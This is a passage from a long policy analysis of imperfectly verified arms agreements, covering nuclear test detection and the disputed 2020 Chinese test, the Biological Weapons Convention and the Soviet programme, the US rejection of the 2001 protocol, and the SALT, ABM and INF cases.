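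Proof that the explosions were nuclear came more slowly. A station in northern Canada detected xenon from the 2006 test about two weeks later. A station in Japan detected it 55 days after the 2013 test, but no station found any after the 2009 test. Seismologists were still sure that the 2009 event was an explosion, and since North Korea had announced a nuclear test, few people doubted that it was nuclear. If a government had denied responsibility, the missing gas would have mattered more, and other countries would have wanted to send inspectors.

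Baker found no known major failure in the network's record. That is encouraging, but a successfully hidden test would not appear in the record, and North Korea wanted the world to notice its tests.

### The accusation against China

Since 2019 the United States has suggested in its compliance reports that Russia and China are probably testing in secret, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) from SWP, a German foreign policy institute. On 6 February 2026 DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, said that China had held a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Michigan Public, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the claims "outright lies".

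Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said the same day that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. On 17 February, Yeaw of the State Department put the event at 09:18 GMT and its magnitude at 2.75. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the signal came from a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur. Floyd then confirmed that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart, but said they were too small for anyone to judge their cause from its data alone. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, quotes both of Floyd's statements.

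The formula above gives a yield of about five tons for the 2020 event, which had a magnitude of 2.75. The State Department's estimate is 10 tons, according to SWP. The weakest of ten Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996 had a magnitude of 4.9, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), which implies a yield roughly 700 times that of the 2020 event.

Washington says that China muffled the explosion. SWP calculates that a muffled test producing this signal would have yielded at least 200 to 400 tons, and suggests that the second tremor was the cavity collapsing. It treats this high yield as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear, since permitted experiments are less powerful. This reasoning is circular, because the yield estimate already assumes a muffled test. A chemical explosion of five or ten tons would also fit the magnitude. SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive,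 but thinks the pattern matches neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast.

Liang reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. It found strong compressional waves, which can indicate an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can look similar when the data come mainly from one good station.

The location is uncertain too. SWP puts the event beneath the test site, but the coordinates in CTBTO's statement place the two tremors almost 60 kilometres apart and each roughly 100 kilometres from where China used to test. If one tremor was an explosion and the other a cavity collapse it caused, both must have come from the same place. Either that explanation is wrong or the coordinates are off by tens of kilometres, which is possible with signals this weak.

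Other public evidence has not settled the matter. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that the images neither supported nor disproved the accusation. The United States may hold intercepted messages or air samples, but it has not revealed any. China has a large earthquake-monitoring network that is mostly closed to foreigners. The Columbia University geophysicist Paul Richards argues in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* that the network's data could decide the question.

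In August 1997, American officials accused Russia of a nuclear test after what turned out to be an undersea earthquake off Novaya Zemlya. Meier notes that seismic stations outside the United States helped to correct the error. Independent monitoring therefore protects honest states from false accusations as well as exposing cheaters.

Had the CTBT been in force in 2020, the United States could have asked for an on-site inspection, but it would have had to choose where to look. An inspection area may be no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction, which is too small to include both of the CTBTO's locations, let alone the test site. China's own seismic data would have improved the inspectors' chances. The Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to the Nevada test site to build confidence, but both countries declined, according to SWP. By September 2026 the Trump administration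 was raising its suspicions with Beijing in quiet talks, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

### What a hidden test would be worth

Test ban monitoring cannot be airtight, because no seismic network could verify compliance with the treaty's limit of zero yield. The treaty permits subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the United States conducts them regularly. By SWP's figures, the nuclear energy they release equals that of about a tenth of a milligram of TNT. A forbidden experiment could release thousands of times more and still be far too weak for any distant sensor to detect.

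Under Nitze's standard of effective verification, the important question is what a state could gain from the tests it could hide. Liang lists what the 2012 panel thought tests of different sizes could achieve:

- Tests barely large enough to sustain a chain reaction could help with safety and answer some questions about computer models of weapons.
- Tests of up to 100 tons could also help a state develop simple, low-yield fission weapons.
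- Tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help it improve the design of a bomb's explosive compression and check compact weapons.

The 2012 panel thought that even Russia and China would need several multi-kiloton tests before they could trust a long-range thermonuclear weapon of a type outside their past experience. Monitors would probably detect tests of that size, even if they were muffled.

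The 2002 panel thought that a new nuclear state would have the most to learn from testing, but would be bad at hiding tests and would lack the expertise to learn much from tiny ones. Russia and China would be better at both, although the panel thought that hidden tests would add little to the threat from the weapons those countries had already tested.

That judgement is easier to accept for Russia, which inherited the results of 715 Soviet tests, than for China, which conducted only 45 and had poorer instruments. China has expanded its arsenal from about 300 warheads to 600 in recent years. SWP thinks that a test of a few hundred tons could help China improve its computer simulations and develop small battlefield warheads, perhaps for a war over Taiwan. If so, hidden tests could be militarily useful even though they are too small to produce a new strategic weapon.

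A government can use the measurements to estimate how large a hidden test could be, but not to decide how much to worry about Chinese battlefield warheads. It also has to consider that, without a ban, China could test openly at full yield, with good instruments and no need to muffle the explosion. SWP reports that most experts expect China to gain more than any other country if full-scale testing resumes.

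## The Biological Weapons Convention, an agreement without verification

Unlike the nuclear test ban, which has a worldwide monitoring network but is not in force, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 is in force without any monitoring system. Nearly every country is a member. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union began to expand its biological weapons programme into the largest in history, and Western governments took more than 15 years to learn how big it was.

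The Biological Weapons Convention is the best example for those who think a weakly verified limit is worse than none. It failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons program, but it is less clear that the treaty left other countries worse off than they would have been without it.

### Why there were no inspections

Until 1969 governments negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together and made little progress, partly because several armies wanted to keep their chemical weapons. Britain then proposed a separate ban on biological weapons. The minister Fred Mulley announced a draft that would outlaw their use, production and possession, according to *Chemical and Biological Warfare* in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. Under the British plan, the UN Secretary-General would automatically investigate any complaint of a biological attack.

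That November, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He called the weapons' consequences "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". Germs take days to make people ill, and the wind may carry them to the wrong place. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that it was not in a rich nuclear power's interest to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer states could copy.

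In secret American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft sprayed germs upwind of barges carrying caged monkeys, and the results suggested that one plane could infect people over a very large area. But Nixon's advisers thought the United States was unlikely to need such a weapon.

American officials also thought inspection could not work, because a vaccine plant can make weapons and a dangerous quantity needs little space. The Soviet Union would not have accepted intrusive inspections anyway. According to Hansard (1971), the minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that the final text came directly from a Soviet draft of March 1971. It left out the automatic investigations, and a member of Parliament asked the government to try to restore them at the UN.

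Signing on these terms was reasonable for Washington. It had already given up biological weapons, so the treaty's main restriction would put it at no further disadvantage if the Soviet Union violated the treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in April 1972, and the treaty took effect in March 1975.

### What the treaty has instead

The treaty forbids members to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A flask of anthrax may therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons laboratory. Edward Lacey, a senior State Department verification official, told Congress in 2001 that a government has to know a programme's purpose to judge whether it is legal, which usually takes a human source inside the programme. He also said that a militarily significant biological arsenal requires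 only pounds of agent, while a comparable chemical one requires many tons (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002).

A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can consult it directly or ask for a meeting of all the members. Cuba asked for such a meeting in 1997, accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and the members could not reach a firm conclusion.

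A member can also complain to the UN Security Council, which may order an investigation. Each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, so the procedure is of little use against the states with the most advanced laboratories. No member used it for half a century, until Russia accused the United States in October 2022 of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Few governments believed the accusation, but the treaty offered no impartial way to refute it, so the lack of inspectors can also harm a state that complies.

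In 1986 the members agreed to exchange annual declarations about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and past weapons work. In most years since, fewer than half have submitted a declaration, and nobody checks the contents. The treaty had no permanent staff until 2006, when the members created a three-person office.

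### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s, while its diplomats were negotiating and signing the ban, its leaders decided to expand the work. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, helped persuade them that new genetic engineering techniques could produce better weapons and that Soviet biology had fallen behind.

In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making vaccines and medicines. It did make some, but its main purpose was to develop weapons. By the late 1980s, Biopreparat and the Defence Ministry's own institutes employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites. Their scientists worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and bred strains that resisted antibiotics.

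The Soviet military relied mainly on factories that could begin mass production if war approached. One of the largest was at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Its former director, Ken Alibek, wrote that it could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year. Some of Alibek's other claims remain unconfirmed, but American officials who visited Stepnogorsk in the 1990s found ten 20,000-litre fermenters.

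### From suspicion to proof

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and repeated that explanation when the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980. It would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council.

American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a weapons plant, since breathing in the spores causes a different illness from eating infected meat. But the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Some outside experts, including Meselson, found the official story plausible, and in 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to present it.

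Meselson could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His team interviewed the victims' families and plotted where each victim had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores. In 1994 the team concluded that the laboratory was the source and that the escaped spores had weighed less than about a gram.

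Since 1984, the US government had accused the Soviet Union of running an illegal weapons programme, but it did not know its size. Poorly supported US claims about toxin warfare in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia had also damaged the government's credibility. The clearest evidence came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the whole system. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States three years later and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

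Biopreparat was founded about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. In the earlier model of detection over time, a gap that long is consistent with an annual chance of detection of only a few percent. At 5 percent a year, for example, a programme would have a 46 percent chance of staying hidden for 15 years.

In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors complained to Mikhail Gorbachev's government. They did so privately because their leaders wanted Soviet cooperation on German reunification and nuclear arms cuts. Soviet officials denied everything but let Western experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them, but the experts left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, admitted that the work had continued after 1972 and ordered it to stop.

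Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September on further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, mainly over access to military laboratories. The State Department has said in recent compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Pasechnik's evidence led to an admission and the closure of much of Biopreparat, but it did not open the military sites to visits.

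### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq and South Africa also had secret programmes. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, says they did the same as the Soviet Union, but the two countries had different obligations under the treaty. South Africa had ratified it in 1975 and was fully bound by it when it began Project Coast in 1981. The project's small biological part produced poisons and germs for assassinations. Iraq had signed in 1972 but was not fully bound during the 1980s, because it did not ratify until 1991, when the UN required it to after the Gulf War. By the time of that war, Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin.

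Iraq also provides the best evidence of what inspectors can find. After the war, UN inspectors had far greater powers there than any treaty would give them. In 1991 they visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory. The Iraqis said it would make animal feed, and the inspectors could not disprove this on the spot. They later discovered that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Four years of checking records and asking questions forced Iraq to admit in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. The following month, after a senior official defected, it admitted that it had put them into weapons.

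### Did the treaty shield the cheater?

R Street argues that the treaty restrained the countries that complied with it and gave the Soviet Union a "shield" for its huge secret programme. It says the compliant countries were worse off because they did not expect the violation.

Britain and the United States had ended their offensive biological weapons programs independently of the treaty. Britain gave up offensive work in the 1950s, and Nixon renounced the weapons more than two years before the treaty existed, for reasons that did not depend on Soviet promises. Even if the treaty talks had failed, the Soviet Union would probably still have faced a United States without biological weapons.

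The more serious charge against the treaty is that it created false confidence. By 1975 some American experts believed that the renunciation and the treaty had essentially ended the danger of germ warfare. A government that believed this had less reason to fund vaccines or search for hidden laboratories. But the Soviet Union had kept its weapons work secret since long before 1972, so the West would have known little about it even without the treaty.

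Most of the evidence suggests that the Soviet Union would have built much the same programme without the treaty, though this is uncertain. Soviet work on biological weapons was already decades old. Ovchinnikov argued for expanding it by pointing to a scientific race with the West, which would have existed anyway. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped, so the absence of a treaty would hardly have reassured them. If there had been no ban, Soviet leaders could also have expanded the programme without the expense and inconvenience of a civilian cover.

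One could argue instead that the treaty encouraged the Soviet programme by making American restraint permanent. Nixon's renunciation was a policy that a later president could reverse, while the treaty was legally binding. Nixon also stopped the production of chemical weapons in 1969, but no treaty banned it, and the United States resumed production in 1987, citing the large Soviet stockpile. Without the BWC, Ronald Reagan might have revived the biological programme as well, and that prospect might have restrained Moscow. But the Soviet Union kept a huge chemical arsenal despite the danger of an American revival, and the US military was much less interested in germs than in nerve gas.

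The treaty also gave the West an advantage after the violation came to light. In 1990 the ambassadors could accuse Moscow of breaking its word, and two years later Yeltsin needed to show that Russia would keep its obligations. If biological weapons had been legal, the programme Pasechnik revealed would have been alarming but would not have broken any agreement.

These considerations concern only the Soviet Union. The earlier model of whether to sign also had a single partner, and a treaty brings no benefit if that partner is certain to cheat. But the BWC had many members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that false confidence about the Soviet Union reduced US security by 6 units, and that each country the treaty dissuaded from building these weapons increased it by 2. The treaty would then have produced a net gain of 10 − 6 = 4 units if it dissuaded five countries, but a net loss of 2 if it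 dissuaded only two.

Nobody knows how many countries have biological weapons. American officials suspected four when the treaty was signed and about ten by the end of the 1980s, so the ban did not stop the weapons from spreading at first. The trend later reversed. Recent State Department reports say that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, and raise concerns about China and Iran. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) counts only eight states that have not joined the treaty.

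Richard Guthrie argues in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the treaty had "a major part to play" in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. But countries may also have avoided them for the same reasons Nixon did. Lewis writes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that these weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and may infect the attacker. If these drawbacks are the main reason for restraint, the treaty deserves less credit, and the Soviet Union gained less from cheating than the size of its programme suggests.

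R Street is right that the treaty neither prevented nor exposed the Soviet violation. Its claim that the treaty left honest countries at a serious disadvantage is much weaker, because the most important of them had already given up their biological weapons and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### Adding inspections, 1992 to 2001

After the Gulf War and Pasechnik's revelations, the members tried to add verification to the treaty. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts examined 21 possible measures, from studying scientific publications to taking samples inside laboratories. They concluded that no single measure could show whether a country was complying, but that some combinations could help.

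A conference in 1994 then set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, was to consider measures "including possible verification measures" for a legally binding agreement. Talks began in 1995. By 2001 the draft was 343 pages long and full of disputed passages, so the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, wrote a 218-page compromise. This protocol, or supplementary treaty, had three main parts:

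- Members would have to declare certain facilities, such as biodefence laboratories and plants working with the most dangerous germs.
- An international staff would make routine visits to a random selection of the declared sites.
- A member could request an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or of any suspicious site, declared or not. A council of members would decide whether it went ahead, and no country would have a veto.

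The investigations would have been the largest change. Under the BWC alone, an accused permanent member of the Security Council can block any inquiry.

### Why Washington refused

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the group that the United States would not support the draft and that no changes could make it acceptable. He made two main complaints in the speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), and they need separate answers.

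Mahley's first complaint was that the protocol would not catch cheats. In the United States alone, thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of sites could do work relevant to biological weapons. Members would declare only a few such sites, chosen almost arbitrarily, and visitors would see only a sample of those. Most visits would take place in countries with large biotechnology industries, the countries least likely to be building weapons.

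An example with invented numbers shows how serious this problem was. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 200 and receives ten routine visits a year. A weapons laboratory at an undeclared site will never be visited. A laboratory inside a declared plant has a 5 percent chance of a visit each year. If visitors would recognise it only one time in five, the annual chance of detection is 1 percent. That would not deter a government with much to gain from biological weapons.

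The complaint applies much less to investigations, which could cover undeclared sites on the basis of intelligence. In *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley said, when asked about investigations, that they were not among the main American objections and could have "at least some value", but that this particular protocol would not make them effective.

The second complaint was that the protocol would expose secrets. A visitor to a drug plant might work out how much it could produce, and so the size of its market, or see how it arranged its equipment to save money. Competitors or hostile governments could make false accusations that a company could refute only by revealing more. Biodefence was a greater worry, because a list of the threats a country is preparing for also suggests where it is unprepared. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme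 of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose. Mahley denied that lobbying by the pharmaceutical industry had decided the matter.

Some of these risks were probably manageable. Britain and several other countries held practice visits to vaccine and drug plants during the 1990s and reported that the hosts could protect their commercial secrets. The biodefence risks were harder to manage. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects. In one of them, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to find out whether anyone would notice. That experiment supports Mahley's first complaint, since a small secret factory was easy to set up. It also shows why Washington might not have wanted to make declarations, because other countries could have taken the project for a violation.

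Coe and Vaynman's model shows that both complaints can be true at once. Mahley went further and said that even "the most intrusive and extensive on-site activities physically possible" would not yield useful or complete information. If he was right, stricter inspections would have increased the risks without making the protocol work.

Two other objections had little to do with detection. Some countries wanted to end the export controls that a group of mostly Western states imposed on biological equipment, and Mahley feared that the protocol would weaken those controls. He also doubted that the Senate would approve the text.

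### Was this the perfect blocking the useful?

The United States did not formally demand airtight verification in 2001. Mahley asked whether the protocol's "utility outweighs its risk", which is the right kind of question, and concluded that "not having this Protocol is better than having one". A government that rejects a protocol because it expects a 1 percent chance of detection and substantial drawbacks is not demanding perfection.

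But Mahley's estimate of the benefits was too narrow. He concentrated on whether routine visits would uncover a weapons programme, when it would have been more useful to compare the protocol with the existing treaty, which gave no right of investigation. If the protocol had existed in 1979, other countries could have demanded to send doctors to Sverdlovsk. Meselson's team found the source of the outbreak 13 years later from interviews and a map. Investigators arriving within months would have had more to work with, and a Soviet refusal to admit them would itself have been evidence. Analysts could also have compared declarations with trade records, which is how the UN caught Iraq.

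James Leonard, a former American ambassador to the Geneva disarmament talks, gave a House subcommittee a similar judgment two weeks before the rejection. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), he acknowledged the draft's flaws but thought that completing it would make the United States safer.

The protocol would not have guaranteed access. The Soviet Union obstructed Western experts in 1991 even after a defector had told them where to look, and Russia later kept its military laboratories closed. Compromises that the United States had sought also weakened the draft. Mahley acknowledged that its biodefence provisions included several American demands, then complained that the gaps in the declarations would let a cheater hide.

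How the United States refused is stronger evidence of a lost opportunity than its arguments for refusing. It did not try to save the investigations by dropping the routine visits. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, reported shock that the United States had rejected the whole idea of a binding protocol along with the draft. The alternatives the United States offered that autumn included national criminal laws, codes of conduct for scientists and stronger UN investigations of alleged attacks. In December it proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year.

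The talks might have failed even with American support, because they worked by consensus and other governments had objections of their own. The Acronym Institute also reported suspicions that some delegations had praised the text to "score cheap points" because they expected the Americans to reject it.

The 2001 refusal was therefore partly a case of rejecting useful verification because it was imperfect. The United States had good reasons to doubt the routine visits and to worry about their effect on its biodefence work. It had weaker reasons for giving up the investigations, which would have improved on a system in which Russia and China can veto any inquiry into themselves.

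### The repair effort since 2022

For two decades the members held regular meetings but did not negotiate about verification. The American position began to soften in 2021, when Bonnie Jenkins, a senior State Department official, proposed a working group on measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance" (CBW Events, 2022). In December 2022 the members created a working group on strengthening the treaty, whose seven topics included compliance and verification.

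Donald Trump surprised the group's members in September 2025 when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Specialists such as Fluegel (2025) suggested how such a system might work, but the administration published no plan. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the chemical and biological disarmament blog The Trench, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on the subject.

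In December 2025 DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, gave more details at an event in Geneva. DiNanno said AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, screen orders for synthetic DNA and monitor the supply chains for relevant equipment. DiNanno added that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures" but did not explain how, and did not mention AI in a closing call for effective verification. Monitoring supply chains may be the most promising of these uses, since purchases of bacterial nutrients exposed Iraq's weapons program. But software that searches trade data and publications can only suggest where to look. Inspectors would still need the right to visit those sites, which the proposal did not include.

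The working group missed its deadline that month and continued into 2026. In February its members disagreed over whether every verification measure had to be legally binding or some could be voluntary, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). Insisting that every measure be binding could prevent the adoption of voluntary ones that the members might accept now.

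In August, Iran and Russia were the main objectors to the draft report, while the United States questioned its references to legally binding measures. By the end of that session, the members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a final agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

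The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026), Secretary-General António Guterres credited the treaty with helping to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than 50 years, but pointed out that it still had no way to verify compliance. The draft before the delegates would create another working group to discuss what verification might involve, but would not set up verification itself. A review conference in 2027 would decide what to do next.

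## How other imperfectly verified arms agreements turned out

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, most arms agreements have had some verification, though it was incomplete. Their record helps show whether incomplete verification usually rewards cheaters. Some violators escaped notice and kept what they gained, but in several of the best-documented cases the other side noticed in time and found it harder to decide how to respond than to detect the violation.

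### Baker's count of failures

Baker reviewed three groups of nuclear agreements, mainly using reports from the IAEA and from NTI, a research group that tracks weapons programmes. Baker listed the known serious violations in each group and checked whether the monitoring system of the time had caught them. The strongest system in each group had no known major failure.

| Purpose of the agreements | Strongest system | Known attempts at serious violation | Known major failures |
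|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons | IAEA inspections that can reach undeclared sites | One, by Iran | None |
| Limiting American and Russian missiles | Data exchange, inspections and satellites | One, by Russia | None |
| Banning nuclear tests | Worldwide sensor network | None | None |

This record is clean but very short. A system with only an even chance of catching each violation would still catch two in a row a quarter of the time. States may have made few attempts because they expected to be caught, which would itself be a success, or because few of them wanted to cheat.

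Baker acknowledges that nobody can count violations that stayed secret, but gives two reasons to think there were few. States that build nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige want others to know about them, although Israel and South Africa were slow to announce theirs. New governments also tend to reveal what their predecessors hid. Both reasons apply better to finished arsenals than to small illegal experiments.

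Even inspectors are often unsure whether a country has undeclared nuclear material or activities. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 countries under its strongest inspection system.

### What the nuclear inspectors missed

The weaker verification systems did worse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons, and the rest must accept IAEA inspections. The early inspections seem to have worked well at declared sites, where Baker found no state that had tried to divert enough material for a bomb. But they missed secret sites, including some in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

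Experts say the negotiators left this gap because they thought that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, that most countries could not build all the necessary plants on their own, and that governments would refuse to let inspectors go wherever they liked.

Iraq showed that it was dangerous to rely on the intelligence agencies. The Gulf War of 1991, not the inspections, stopped its secret nuclear programme. Part of the programme was in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and other governments learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after it lost the war. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to seize uranium from an inspected reactor, but it dropped the plan because coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed.

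That is strong evidence for critics of weak verification. But a programme that inspectors miss can still fail. Seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while members of the treaty, and when Baker wrote in 2023, only North Korea had built any. Inspections were only partly responsible for this. For example, Israel bombed Syria's reactor, and South Korea and Yugoslavia gave up their programmes.

North Korea, the one that succeeded, was caught soon after it accepted inspections, when inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy failed to stop the programme, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty several years before it had a bomb.

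Strong inspection powers have not guaranteed a strong response to violations in other fields either. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can send inspectors to any member state. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Syria used chemical weapons anyway and failed to comply with inspections. Its penalty under the convention was to lose some of its rights as a member.

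### SALT I and its loopholes

The first SALT agreement, signed in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The United States could keep 1,054 missile silos and the Soviet Union 1,618. The Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared espionage, so each side relied on its own satellites and other sensors.

Either side could take its suspicions to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, defended the secrecy in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said it had made the exchanges candid and direct, though he accepted that it clashed with the American preference for openness. The secrecy also made it hard for the public to judge whether the commission had settled a complaint.

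The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) gives a mixed verdict on SALT I. The Soviet Union began hiding more of its activities from American sensors. Vigorous complaints in the commission stopped this concealment from expanding further, but the committee expected most of what already existed to continue.

The most damaging surprises were missiles that the agreement did not clearly forbid. American negotiators thought they had prevented the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but Soviet engineers then fitted the much larger SS-19 into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. The United States had also let the Soviet Union have more missile submarines to compensate for its geographical disadvantage, but a new Soviet submarine missile with a longer range than expected removed part of that disadvantage. Accurate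 satellite counts of every silo and submarine would not have prevented either development. The negotiators needed better forecasts of Soviet weapons and a more precise text.

Americans disagreed about whether Moscow had actually cheated. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a 1978 press article, describes a report in which Secretary of State Cyrus Vance admitted that Moscow had taken full advantage of loopholes but found no clear-cut violations. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had just published an article subtitled "The Russians Are Cheating!" By 1985 the Reagan administration had concluded that there was a "pattern of Soviet noncompliance" that included SALT I, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

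The specific charge that Baker records concerned the use of former missile sites. Few people have accused either superpower of the most serious violation possible, keeping far more launchers than allowed, so satellites seem to have been good enough for verifying the agreement's main limit. The satellites' task was easy, though, because either side could expand its forces greatly without cheating. The limit did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains.

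### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also signed in 1972, restricted defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior might help guide defensive missiles.

In the summer of 1983 the United States revealed that it had found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 800 kilometres from the nearest border, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Work had begun around 1979. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in a December 1986 note, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that it contradicted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

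Hardliners in Washington thought the radar showed that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war. It was a violation, but it was much less threatening than it looked, and the motive was apparently cost. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by two Soviet arms control experts, who wrote that a legal site in the far north would have meant building in brutal weather, without roads or other infrastructure, so the defence ministry chose an easier place inland.

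The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union took the radar down. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, also rejected the Soviet explanation. Construction stopped in October 1988. A year later, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). Dismantling began in May 1990.

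The Soviet Union had damaged its reputation and paid for a radar it never used. American verification was effective by Nitze's standard, since the United States discovered the violation before the radar could do any harm and eventually had it reversed. But a 30-storey building that takes a decade to construct is about as easy to find as a violation can be. It still took almost seven years after the violation became public for the radar to be dismantled, and that happened because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the next treaty more than the radar.

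### The missile Russia kept

The INF Treaty had much stronger verification. Under it, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet side 1,846, according to the Acronym Institute. Inspectors made short-notice visits and watched a missile plant in each country around the clock. Inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, after which the two countries relied on satellites and other intelligence.

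Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explains how Russia disguised the tests. The INF Treaty allowed a country to test a long-range missile from a fixed launcher if it intended to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia fired the 9M729 to a range well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then to a range under 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-based missile with a forbidden range.

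The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives a timeline, partly based on press reports. American intelligence noticed suspicious activity by 2008. The Obama administration raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014. Russia apparently began deploying the missile in December 2016. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggests that the finding may have taken six years because analysts disagreed about the missile's range or because the early tests stayed within the limit.

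That was slow, but the United States still confronted Russia roughly three years before it deployed the missiles. In early 2017 James Mattis, the incoming defence secretary, said the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". Five years after the first accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth as many intermediate-range missiles as the Soviet Union had before the treaty.

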